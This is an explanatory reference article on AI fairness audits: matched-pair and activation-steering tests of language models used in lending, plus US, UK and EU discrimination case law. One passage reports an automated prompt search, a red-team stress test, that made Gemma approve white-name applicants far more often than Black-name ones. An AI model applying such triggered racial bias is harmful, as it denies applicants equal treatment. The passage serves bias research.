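# Should AI fairness audits target internal mechanisms or observable outcomes?

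## What does a fairness audit of an AI system examine?

A fairness audit of an AI system tests whether the system disadvantages people because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Auditors and academic researchers run these tests on software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or recommends who should get a loan. An outcome audit uses only the system's inputs, such as applications, and its outputs, such as decisions, scores or rankings. A mechanism audit examines or alters the computation in between to learn how the system reaches its outputs. The two kinds of audit can give different results for the same system, and researchers and regulators disagree about what to do when that happens.

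Suppose a bank gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a request) a short description of each mortgage applicant and asks it to approve or deny the loan. Banks do not normally work this way, but researchers use the setup as a test bed. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built one version with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Each application listed a name, a credit score band, an annual income, the loan amount requested, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and a county. The model had to reply A to approve or B to deny.

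### What an outside tester can see

A tester without privileged access sees only the application and the letter sent in reply. The tester can still learn a good deal by writing new applications, changing one detail at a time, submitting thousands of them and counting the replies.

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. If the model approves 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another, the selection rates are 20% and 15%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The result depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or denials. The same two groups have denial rates of 80% and 85%, which differ by a factor of only 1.06.

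The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines both measures for software used in hiring and promotion, and bars employers from using such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Where a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In an example from New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The required calculations are all simple arithmetic like this, and auditors don't have to examine the tool's internal workings to do them.

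The arithmetic can be fragile. In the same example the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have lifted it to about 0.90. (The city lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify the omission.)

A larger difficulty is that an impact ratio does not identify the cause of a disparity. A lender's model might approve 15% of one group and 20% of another because it marks people down for their race, or because applicants in the first group had weaker finances on average. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that observable risk factors explained most of the gap in American lenders' denials. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, and race-blind automated underwriting systems approved them less often.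 A gap of one or two percentage points remained, which the economists attributed at least partly to risk factors they could not observe directly.

An auditor can separate the two explanations by holding the finances constant in matched pairs. Each pair consists of two applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected attribute, such as a first name. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 such pairs, each with one name that Americans associate with Black people and one they associate with white people. Gemma looks fair when judged by its approvals. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, an impact ratio of 0.995. Its decision differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10.

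### What the weights add

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to compute its outputs. Some developers publish them, as Google did for Gemma. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and record each intermediate step of the computation.

In rough outline, the model turns each fragment of the application into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers (48 in this version of Gemma), and each layer computes updated lists from the ones it receives. The list a layer computes for a given point in the text is called an activation. Layer by layer, information from the earlier fragments (the name, the income, the credit score) collects at the last position in the text. There the model scores every possible next fragment, and its decision is whichever of A and B scores higher.

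Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, liken the output of each layer to a snapshot. Subtracting the snapshots for two nearly identical applications isolates the model's response to the one detail that differs. Tripathy and Buckmann did this for their 1,500 pairs and averaged the results. The average difference between the two sets of names started close to zero, grew through almost all the layers, and nearly vanished in the last one. It was small relative to the activations as a whole, at about 1% of their size in the two layers where the researchers made the comparison. The model gave both groups the same decisions, but a trace of the name persisted through most of its computation.

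An auditor with access to the model's weights can also steer the model, which means changing its activations along a chosen direction while it runs to see whether the output changes. For example, the auditor can add the average difference in activations between two groups.

Computer scientists usually classify audits by the auditor's level of access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses "black-box" for audits in which the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and "white-box" for audits with access to weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small internal change would shift the output). This distinction nearly matches the one between outcome and mechanism audits, except that an auditor with full access may choose to examine only outcomes. For example, a bank that has all of its own model's weights but only counts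 approvals is carrying out an outcome audit.

An audit's method can change its finding. Cyberey and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to classify 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Switching the applicant's stated sex in the text changed the rate of "bad" predictions by less than 1%. When they instead marked the sex as unknown and shifted the model's internal representation of gender, they measured a sensitivity of about 5%, with more "bad" predictions as the representation became more masculine.

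### Two distinctions that cross

Discussions of fairness audits often confuse a legal distinction with a technical one. The legal distinction in US law is between disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that burdens one group more without adequate justification. UK and EU law have close counterparts in direct and indirect discrimination. The distinction currently matters to lenders because in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, according to a notice on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations have since challenged the change in court.

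The technical distinction is between reading a system's outputs and looking inside it.

An audit can test whether a system treats people differently by race using only its outputs, without access to its weights. In a matched-pair audit, two applications differ only in a signal of race, so if the decisions differ, the signal caused the difference. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used this method to audit eight commercial and open models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, adding a race and a credit score to real loan applications. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, by 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low scores.

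The two distinctions therefore give four kinds of audit.

| | Reads outputs only | Looks inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests for unequal treatment** | Change the signal of race in a matched pair and compare decisions, as Bowen and colleagues did | Change the model's internal representation of race or gender and watch the decision, as Cyberey and colleagues did |
| **Tests for unequal results** | Compare approval rates across groups of real applicants, as New York City requires for hiring tools | Trace a gap in approval rates to the neutral-looking inputs that produce it |

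The bottom right-hand cell is the least familiar, but an experiment by Cook and Kazinnik suggests what work there could look like. They replaced the applicant's race on the application with a college, either Howard University (a historically Black institution) or Brigham Young University (where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black). The activations showed a sharp race signal at the college's name and little elsewhere. The college was acting as a proxy, a feature that is not a protected attribute but carries information about one. A lender with unequal approval rates could use the same technique to look for proxies that might be causing them.

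The same statistic can support more than one legal theory. Ogletree, a US employment law firm, points out that a large gap in selection rates that an employer cannot explain may serve as circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination, as well as support a claim of disparate impact.

### Four kinds of internal difference

"The model is biased inside" can mean several things, and people often disagree about mechanism audits because they mean different ones. The literature has no settled terms for these meanings, so the four labels below are this reference's own.

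A model has an *encoded difference* when its activations contain information about group membership. Gemma's activations, for example, differ on average between applications with Black-associated and white-associated names, even when the applications are otherwise identical.

A *steerable difference* exists when artificially amplifying that information changes decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann tested 32 approved applications with white-associated names. When they added a heavily magnified copy of the average difference at certain middle layers of the model, nearly all the approvals became denials.

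A *triggerable difference* exists when a plausible change of prompt, context or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) makes that information change decisions. For example, an automated search rewrote Gemma's underwriting instructions without explicitly telling it to discriminate by race. Under the most damaging version, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names.

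An *operative difference* exists when the information changes scores or decisions in the system as it is used. Gemma's approvals showed no sign of one under the ordinary prompt. But all five open models that Cook and Kazinnik tested in mid-2024 quoted Black applicants higher average interest rates than white applicants with the same finances. The gaps ranged from 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

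An operative difference on matched pairs implies an encoded one, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can only answer two applications differently if something inside it differs. An encoded difference can exist without an operative one, and it may not be steerable. Llama 3.1 also showed a growing internal gap between the two sets of names, but when Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model, its output became incoherent before its decisions flipped reliably.

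Two of the definitions contain a judgement that an auditor would have to defend. The first is what counts as "plausible". The damaging instructions came from a search designed to find a racial gap, and the two versions that opened the widest gaps told the model to weigh the applicant's name, which a careful bank would not do by accident. The two versions that left names out produced smaller gaps, 15.6% against 7.8% and 19.6% against 17.8%. The second judgement is what "as it is used" covers. Command R, one of Cook and Kazinnik's five models, quoted Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower than white applicants when the prompt gave only race and credit score. When the prompt also included income, debts and loan details, it quoted them rates 23 basis points higher. So whether an operative difference exists, and even its direction, can depend on how the lender writes the prompt.

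The dispute is over which of these differences an audit should report as a fault. Depending on the answer, the same result can count as removing bias or hiding it. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14. They present this instruction as a cheap and practical remedy, and for approvals it is one if only operative differences count. Cook and Kazinnik worry that such instructions mask a bias that remains in the model. Their concern is about triggerable differences, since a gap that one sentence in the prompt removes may come back when somebody edits the prompt.

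Cyberey and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a model fails if steering along a protected attribute changes its decisions by more than a negligible amount. Tripathy and Buckmann would have auditors examine internal representations and resistance to hostile prompting as well as outputs. On their evidence, Gemma passes an audit for operative differences in approvals but fails one for steerable differences. Whether it fails for triggerable differences depends on how much weight the auditor gives to prompts that an adversary searched for. Treating every encoded difference as a fault would be stricter still, because any model that can process a name will encode it somewhere. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removing that information would be desirable.

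## How does discrimination law separate unequal treatment from unequal results?

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are separate wrongs in US law, and a claimant needs different evidence for each. Disparate treatment depends on the decision-maker's reasons, while disparate impact depends on results, regardless of the employer's motives.

Congress and the courts developed both theories for human decision-makers. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains only government. Separate statutes cover private employers, landlords and lenders, and *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter for computer scientists, lists them by sector. The most important one for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination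 law, discusses how the existing rules may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

### The cases behind the two theories

Disparate impact entered US law with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's generating station in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965, the company confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the all-white operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of the Labor Department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two general aptitude tests for any job outside that department.

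The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in these requirements. But 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case about a set of tests, including the two Duke Power used, 58% of white candidates passed and 6% of Black candidates did. Those figures give impact ratios of 0.35 and 0.10, although neither came from Duke Power's own applicants. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule still did the same jobs satisfactorily and won promotions.

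The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. He also wrote that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified candidates. An employer could keep a test with unequal results if it showed the test was related to the job.

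Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to read the same theory into the Constitution. The case concerned Test 21, a federal vocabulary and reading exam that applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had to pass. Black applicants failed it at about four times the white rate. The Court held that an official act with unequal racial effects violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. Justice White worried that a contrary rule would reach too far, since many tax, welfare and licensing laws place a greater burden on poorer people and therefore on the average Black American. Unequal effects can still be evidence of purpose. For example, if a county's juries never include a Black citizen, there may be no believable innocent explanation.

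The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) made discriminatory purpose harder to prove. Massachusetts considered every qualifying veteran for its civil service jobs before any non-veteran, regardless of exam scores, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee, repeatedly ranked below male veterans who had scored lower than she had. The Court accepted that legislators must have known the rule would disadvantage women, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group. In a footnote, the Court added that an inevitable effect supports a strong inference of purpose, but that the history of the veterans' preference rebutted the inference in this case.

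Under *Feeney*, a constitutional claim about an AI system is difficult. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks whose intent would count, the developers', the users', or that of the people whose past decisions make up the training data. Officials who kept using a screening tool after noticing that it favoured men might still lack the required intent, because they would have known its effect without necessarily wanting it.

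### How a disparate impact case proceeds

Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991. A disparate impact case has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the two sides.

First, the worker shows that a practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The proof is usually statistical, and the employer can dispute the figures or offer its own, as HR-Guide's *EEO* explains. The worker normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the gap, but can challenge a whole decision process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for a language model that reads an entire application and returns one score.

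Disparate impact theory also covers judgement calls. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, sought supervisory jobs that went to white colleagues. The bank left promotions to its supervisors' discretion. In 1988, the U.S. Supreme Court held that workers could use disparate impact to challenge such discretionary systems.

At the second step, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quotes these words from the statute in a dispute over a Pennsylvania transit authority's cutoff score on an entry test. The appeals court in that case had read them strictly, requiring the cutoff to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The Supreme Court had been more lenient in *Davis*, where it also considered standards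 similar to Title VII's. It accepted evidence that Test 21 predicted success in police training, without evidence that it predicted success as a police officer.

Employers usually meet this burden with a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with other federal agencies, accept three types. An employer can show that test scores correlate with job performance, that the test consists of tasks representative of the job, or that it measures a trait that matters for the job.

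Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks this requirement suits AI well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that under the 1964 Act, any screening device faces the same test of whether it measures what the job requires. Other scholars fear that AI tools will pass too easily, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. Suppose a model predicts which recruits will stay for two years and learns to give lower scores to people with long commutes. In a segregated city, commuting distance may be a proxy for race. The employer can still say that it wants staff who stay, and that the model predicts who will.

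At the third step, the worker can still win even if the practice is job-related, provided she identifies an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. The EEOC guidelines tell employers to look for such alternatives as part of any validation study.

This step may be more powerful for software than it was for written exams, because a developer can often retrain a model and compare the results within days. In 2015, Amazon discovered that an experimental résumé screener was penalising female applicants, and it never used the tool. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues that if Amazon had used it anyway, the company would have struggled to deny that an alternative existed, because it could have adjusted the algorithm.

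### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a gap must be at the first step. Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio that way. This rule of thumb guides the agencies' enforcement decisions but does not define a violation, so a court can find a violation when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below.

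If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But chance would almost never produce a gap that large in samples of that size. Under the guidelines, smaller differences may still count when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or when the employer has discouraged one group from applying.

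Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.6, well below 0.8. Yet if the employer picked 8 of the 20 at random, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would appear about 65% of the time. The guidelines allow for this too, and suggest looking at evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. They also make an exception for employers whose special recruiting programmes have drawn an unusual mix of applicants. Even when a ratio below 0.8 is not due to chance, it establishes only the first step of the worker's claim, and the employer can then justify the practice.

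Critics have attacked the rule since its first year. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a later review, calls it arbitrary. The guidelines' section on impact mentions statistical significance twice, though the review complains that it doesn't discuss the subject at all. Because the section doesn't name a test or a threshold, employers and courts have had to choose their own.

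Under the guidelines, the agencies will usually not examine the individual parts of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. However, the U.S. Supreme Court later held that a balanced final result is not a complete defence.

### When correcting a result becomes unequal treatment

An employer that finds a low impact ratio has reason to make changes. But if it changes the result because of the race of the people who did well, those people may have a disparate treatment claim.

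New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams in 2003. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, against 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios, which divide each group's pass rate by the white pass rate, were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

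In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The majority held that discarding the results because of the racial pattern was disparate treatment, however good the city's motives. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates were not enough to meet that standard. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. In effect, an employer has to assess how the second and third steps of a disparate-impact lawsuit would go before it can act on a racial disparity.

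In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race in admissions, even as one factor among many and in pursuit of a diverse student body. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to her own character or abilities.

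The broad reading of these two cases threatens disparate impact law itself. The statute makes employers count results by race and gives them a reason to act on the count. The argument is that if government may not sort people by race, it should not be able to push employers to do so. Justice Scalia made a version of this argument in *Ricci*, writing that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate impact law is consistent with equal protection. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports that doubts about the law's validity have grown since the Harvard decision.

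The narrow reading confines each case to what the Court decided. In *Ricci* the justices interpreted Title VII and left the constitutional question open. They objected to cancelling results after candidates had studied for and taken the exam, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to make a test fair to everyone. The Harvard case concerned the use of individual applicants' race in admissions, and the majority did not rule on disparate impact. Between those decisions, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact but warned that liability must not push defendants into racial quotas. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues for the narrow reading so that institutions can correct systems that are neutral only in form, whether run by people or machines.

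The narrow reading describes the decisions better. The broad reading is a plausible prediction of what the justices would do if a case forced them to decide the question. Without waiting for such a case, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not repeal the 1991 statute, which private workers can still enforce in court.

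The readings differ most over how an AI developer may fix a disparity. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so adding points to one group's scores is risky on either reading. Testing several candidate models before launch and choosing an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups looks much more like the advance design that *Ricci* permits. On the broad reading, even that choice might be suspect, because the developer made it with racial results in mind.

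Meta's settlement with the US government over housing advertisements addressed alleged unequal treatment by adjusting results. The government had alleged that Meta intentionally discriminated by race through the algorithms that chose who saw the ads. Meta agreed to add a second system that keeps rebalancing delivery so that the audience better represents the people eligible to see each ad.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

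The UK and EU counterparts of the two theories differ from them in some details. A defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither system has an equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

Direct discrimination in the UK doesn't require the kind of purpose that Feeney had to prove. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council had only meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the pension age itself depended on sex. In Feeney's Massachusetts case, by contrast, veteran status overlapped heavily with sex but not completely, since many men were not veterans.

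*Essop v Home Office* (2017) dealt with a disparity that nobody could explain. Home Office civil servants had to pass a skills test before applying for promotion to certain grades. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, an impact ratio of about 0.40, and older candidates also did much worse than younger ones. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to show why their group did worse, and that each of them had failed for that reason.

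The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that indirect discrimination requires a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, but not an explanation of how the rule produces it. A significant statistical correlation can establish the link. The employer can still defeat a claim by justifying the test or by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. Under *Essop*, a claimant challenging an AI system could use an outcome audit to establish the causal link without knowing anything about the model's internal workings.

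The reason for the practice mattered a great deal in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (C-83/14, 2015). In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, an electricity company had installed its meters on poles six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read easily, while elsewhere it put them at about eye level. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district, complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma herself.

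The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges, but said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The company had asserted without proof that Roma people did most of the tampering, treating this as common knowledge, which suggested that it was acting on a stereotype. It had also put every household's meter out of reach, whether or not anyone in the household had tampered with one.

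If ethnicity was not the reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The company would then have to prove that it had no less restrictive way to protect its meters, whereas under Title VII the worker has to show that an alternative exists. Bulgaria's equality commission pointed to other electricity distributors that had gone back to accessible meters and used other techniques to stop tampering.

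## Can bias inside a model be unlawful if its decisions are equal?

American courts have sometimes ruled against a biased process even though its overall results were balanced. In those cases, the process had denied particular people an opportunity, or at least an equal chance to compete for one. A difference in a model's activations, by contrast, may harm nobody. No court seems to have ruled on whether such a difference is unlawful in itself, although trial-court decisions are easy to miss. Lawyers therefore have to reason by analogy from cases about exams, contracts and credit files.

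### When balanced results did not excuse the process

In December 1978, a Connecticut welfare agency gave a written exam to 329 candidates for permanent jobs as supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54.17%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (79.54%), so the impact ratio for Black candidates was 0.68. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had done the job provisionally for almost two years. They failed the exam, which ended their chances of a permanent post, and they sued.

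About a month before the trial, Connecticut promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones, which was 22.9% of the Black candidates who had taken the exam and 13.5% of the white ones. An audit of the promotions alone would have found no disadvantage for Black candidates and an impact ratio of 0.59 for white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Justice Brennan relied on a part of Title VII that forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities". The statute protects individuals, he wrote, so promoting other Black candidates was no remedy for the four who had failed. The state still had to show that the exam was related to the job. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the workers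 were being inconsistent, because they had used group statistics to attack the exam but objected when the state used them to defend the process as a whole.

*Teal* clearly applies to hiring systems with several stages. Suppose a language model rejects a disproportionate number of women, and a recruiter then restores the balance by choosing extra women from the remaining applicants. The women whom the model rejected could still bring a disparate impact claim, but an outcome audit that counted only final hires would miss the model's disparity. However, the case supports auditing every intermediate decision much more clearly than every intermediate computation, because the exam in *Teal* eliminated four people, while a middle layer of a neural network eliminates nobody.

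In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court let employers escape liability by proving that they would have made the same decision without considering the worker's sex. Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A worker now establishes a violation of Title VII by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable. The court can then declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire or promote anyone. Under this rule, which covers employment but not credit, a biased process can clearly be unlawful even when the result would have been the same without the bias.

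The Constitution can also protect people from a biased process. Jacksonville, Florida, set aside 10% of city contracts for minority-owned businesses, and an association of contractors sued without showing that any member would otherwise have won a contract. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to let the case proceed. Justice Thomas wrote that the contractors' injury was the denial of equal treatment in the competition, whether or not they would have won. *Injury In Fiction* (Nelson, 2013) points to a similar argument in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). Bakke, a white applicant, could challenge a medical school's racial set-aside even if he could not prove that the school would have admitted him without it.

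### When an unchanged result ended the claim

François Lesage, a white applicant, was rejected from a doctoral programme in counselling psychology at the University of Texas, which considered race in admissions. The programme had 223 applicants for about 20 places, and 73 of them had both better grades and better test scores than he did. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the Supreme Court held that he could not get damages if the university would have rejected him even without considering race. The justices said the rule is different for someone who asks a court to change a continuing programme, who need not prove that he would have succeeded under fair rules.

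The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to private companies in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). Entertainment Studios, a Black-owned television company, sued under an 1866 statute that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. It alleged that race had played a part in Comcast's refusal to carry its channels, which Comcast blamed on low demand and limited capacity. The Court held that Entertainment Studios had to show that Comcast would have acted differently but for race. The majority left open whether the statute covers the process of negotiating a contract as well as the outcome. Justice Ginsburg wrote separately that it should cover both.

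A worker whose job has changed for the worse has less to prove under Title VII. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said that her department had transferred her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular weekday schedule and an unmarked car she could take home. The Supreme Court held that she had to show "some harm" to the terms or conditions of her job, but that the harm did not have to be significant. Justice Kavanaugh would have dropped even that requirement because he considered discriminatory treatment itself a harm.

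Three years earlier, Kavanaugh had written the decision least helpful to people who complain about information inside a computer. The credit reporting agency TransUnion had wrongly labelled 8,185 consumers as potential terrorists or drug traffickers, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the other 6,332 files had stayed in its database. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held by five votes to four that those 6,332 people lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had suffered no concrete harm, even if the agency had broken the statute. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Rules Injury at Law Insufficiently Concrete* quotes the majority comparing the files to an insulting letter that nobody sends. The Court also rejected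 the argument that the files created a risk of future harm serious enough to justify damages.

*TransUnion* was about credit reporting, not discrimination, and SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes the holding as limiting suits for damages in federal court. State courts do not have to follow federal standing rules.

The two lines of cases conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on what the claimant wants. Someone who seeks money for a past decision usually has to show that it would have been different without the bias, but someone who wants a continuing barrier removed may not have to. Even Jacksonville's contractors, though, had to compete under the unequal rule.

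### Can a model's computation be the unlawful process?

Jacksonville wrote its set-aside into an ordinance, but usually nobody chooses how a language model responds to names. That is a serious obstacle to a disparate treatment claim in the United States, because such a claim normally requires a discriminatory purpose. In *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law*, a 2026 Stanford Law School interview, law professor Ralph Richard Banks says that AI systems typically do not use prohibited classifications and have no intent to discriminate.

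A claimant might rely on causation to avoid the question of purpose. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but many women would die younger than many men. The Supreme Court found sex discrimination because the employer would have treated each woman differently but for her sex. The decision makes it harder to defend a model on the ground that its generalisations about groups are accurate.

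*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) applied the same test to employers that had fired workers for being gay or transgender. Justice Gorsuch described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a cause of his dismissal. Firing lesbians as well is no defence. Gorsuch also imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. He wrote that an employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even if it avoids learning which applicants are Black and which are Catholic.

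A matched-pair audit runs much the same test in software. But *Bostock* does not clearly remove the need for a purpose. The employers in *Manhart* and *Bostock* knew they were acting on sex, or on a trait they could not describe without referring to sex. A bank, however, may not know that its model responds to names. Gorsuch's tick-box example helps a claimant if the bank has deliberately avoided finding out, but it has little bearing on a bank that honestly doesn't know.

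European law is more promising for claimants because direct discrimination there does not require intent. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some widely used kinds of algorithm may discriminate directly, contrary to the common assumption that algorithmic bias is mainly indirect discrimination. The classification matters because a defendant usually cannot justify direct discrimination, and accuracy is not an excuse. In the *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out sex-based insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

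Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, describes two ways in which an algorithm might discriminate directly. It might use a criterion that is inseparable from a protected attribute, for example by giving a lower score to applicants who attended a girls' school. Or it might reproduce a human prejudice. UK law treats a manager's unconscious bias as direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth argues that the law should treat a model the same way if it has learned to prefer men because biased recruiters hired men in the past. Nor does she think a claimant needs to find a guilty individual. An employer whose paper form deducts five points for attending a girls' school is liable whatever the person adding up the scores was thinking. (Australian law may be different, because it requires a "person" to discriminate.)

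The argument from prejudice is the weaker of the two. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), by the same three scholars and the computer scientist Hilde Weerts, acknowledges that judges have decided cases about unconscious bias intuitively, without developing a test that would transfer to machines. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a model that favours slow speech because it predicts sales. Slow speech might predict sales only because men tend to speak more slowly and customers prefer men. It is hard to say whether such a model has learned merit or the customers' prejudice.

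The definition of direct discrimination is also disputed. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that it occurs when someone treats a person badly and regards the person's protected characteristic as a reason for doing so. On that account, a bank that did not know its model was sensitive to race would seem to discriminate indirectly at most.

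Weerts and colleagues concentrate on proxies, where the law is clearer. They separate *proxy capacity*, the extent to which a feature reveals a protected attribute, from *proxy use*, the extent to which the model relies on that feature in its predictions. For example, a set of face photographs contains enough information to predict skin colour, but a model trained on them may not use that information to anyone's disadvantage. Proxy capacity is close to what this reference calls an encoded difference, and proxy use is close to an operative one. Direct discrimination requires both capacity and use, and the person must be worse off as a result.

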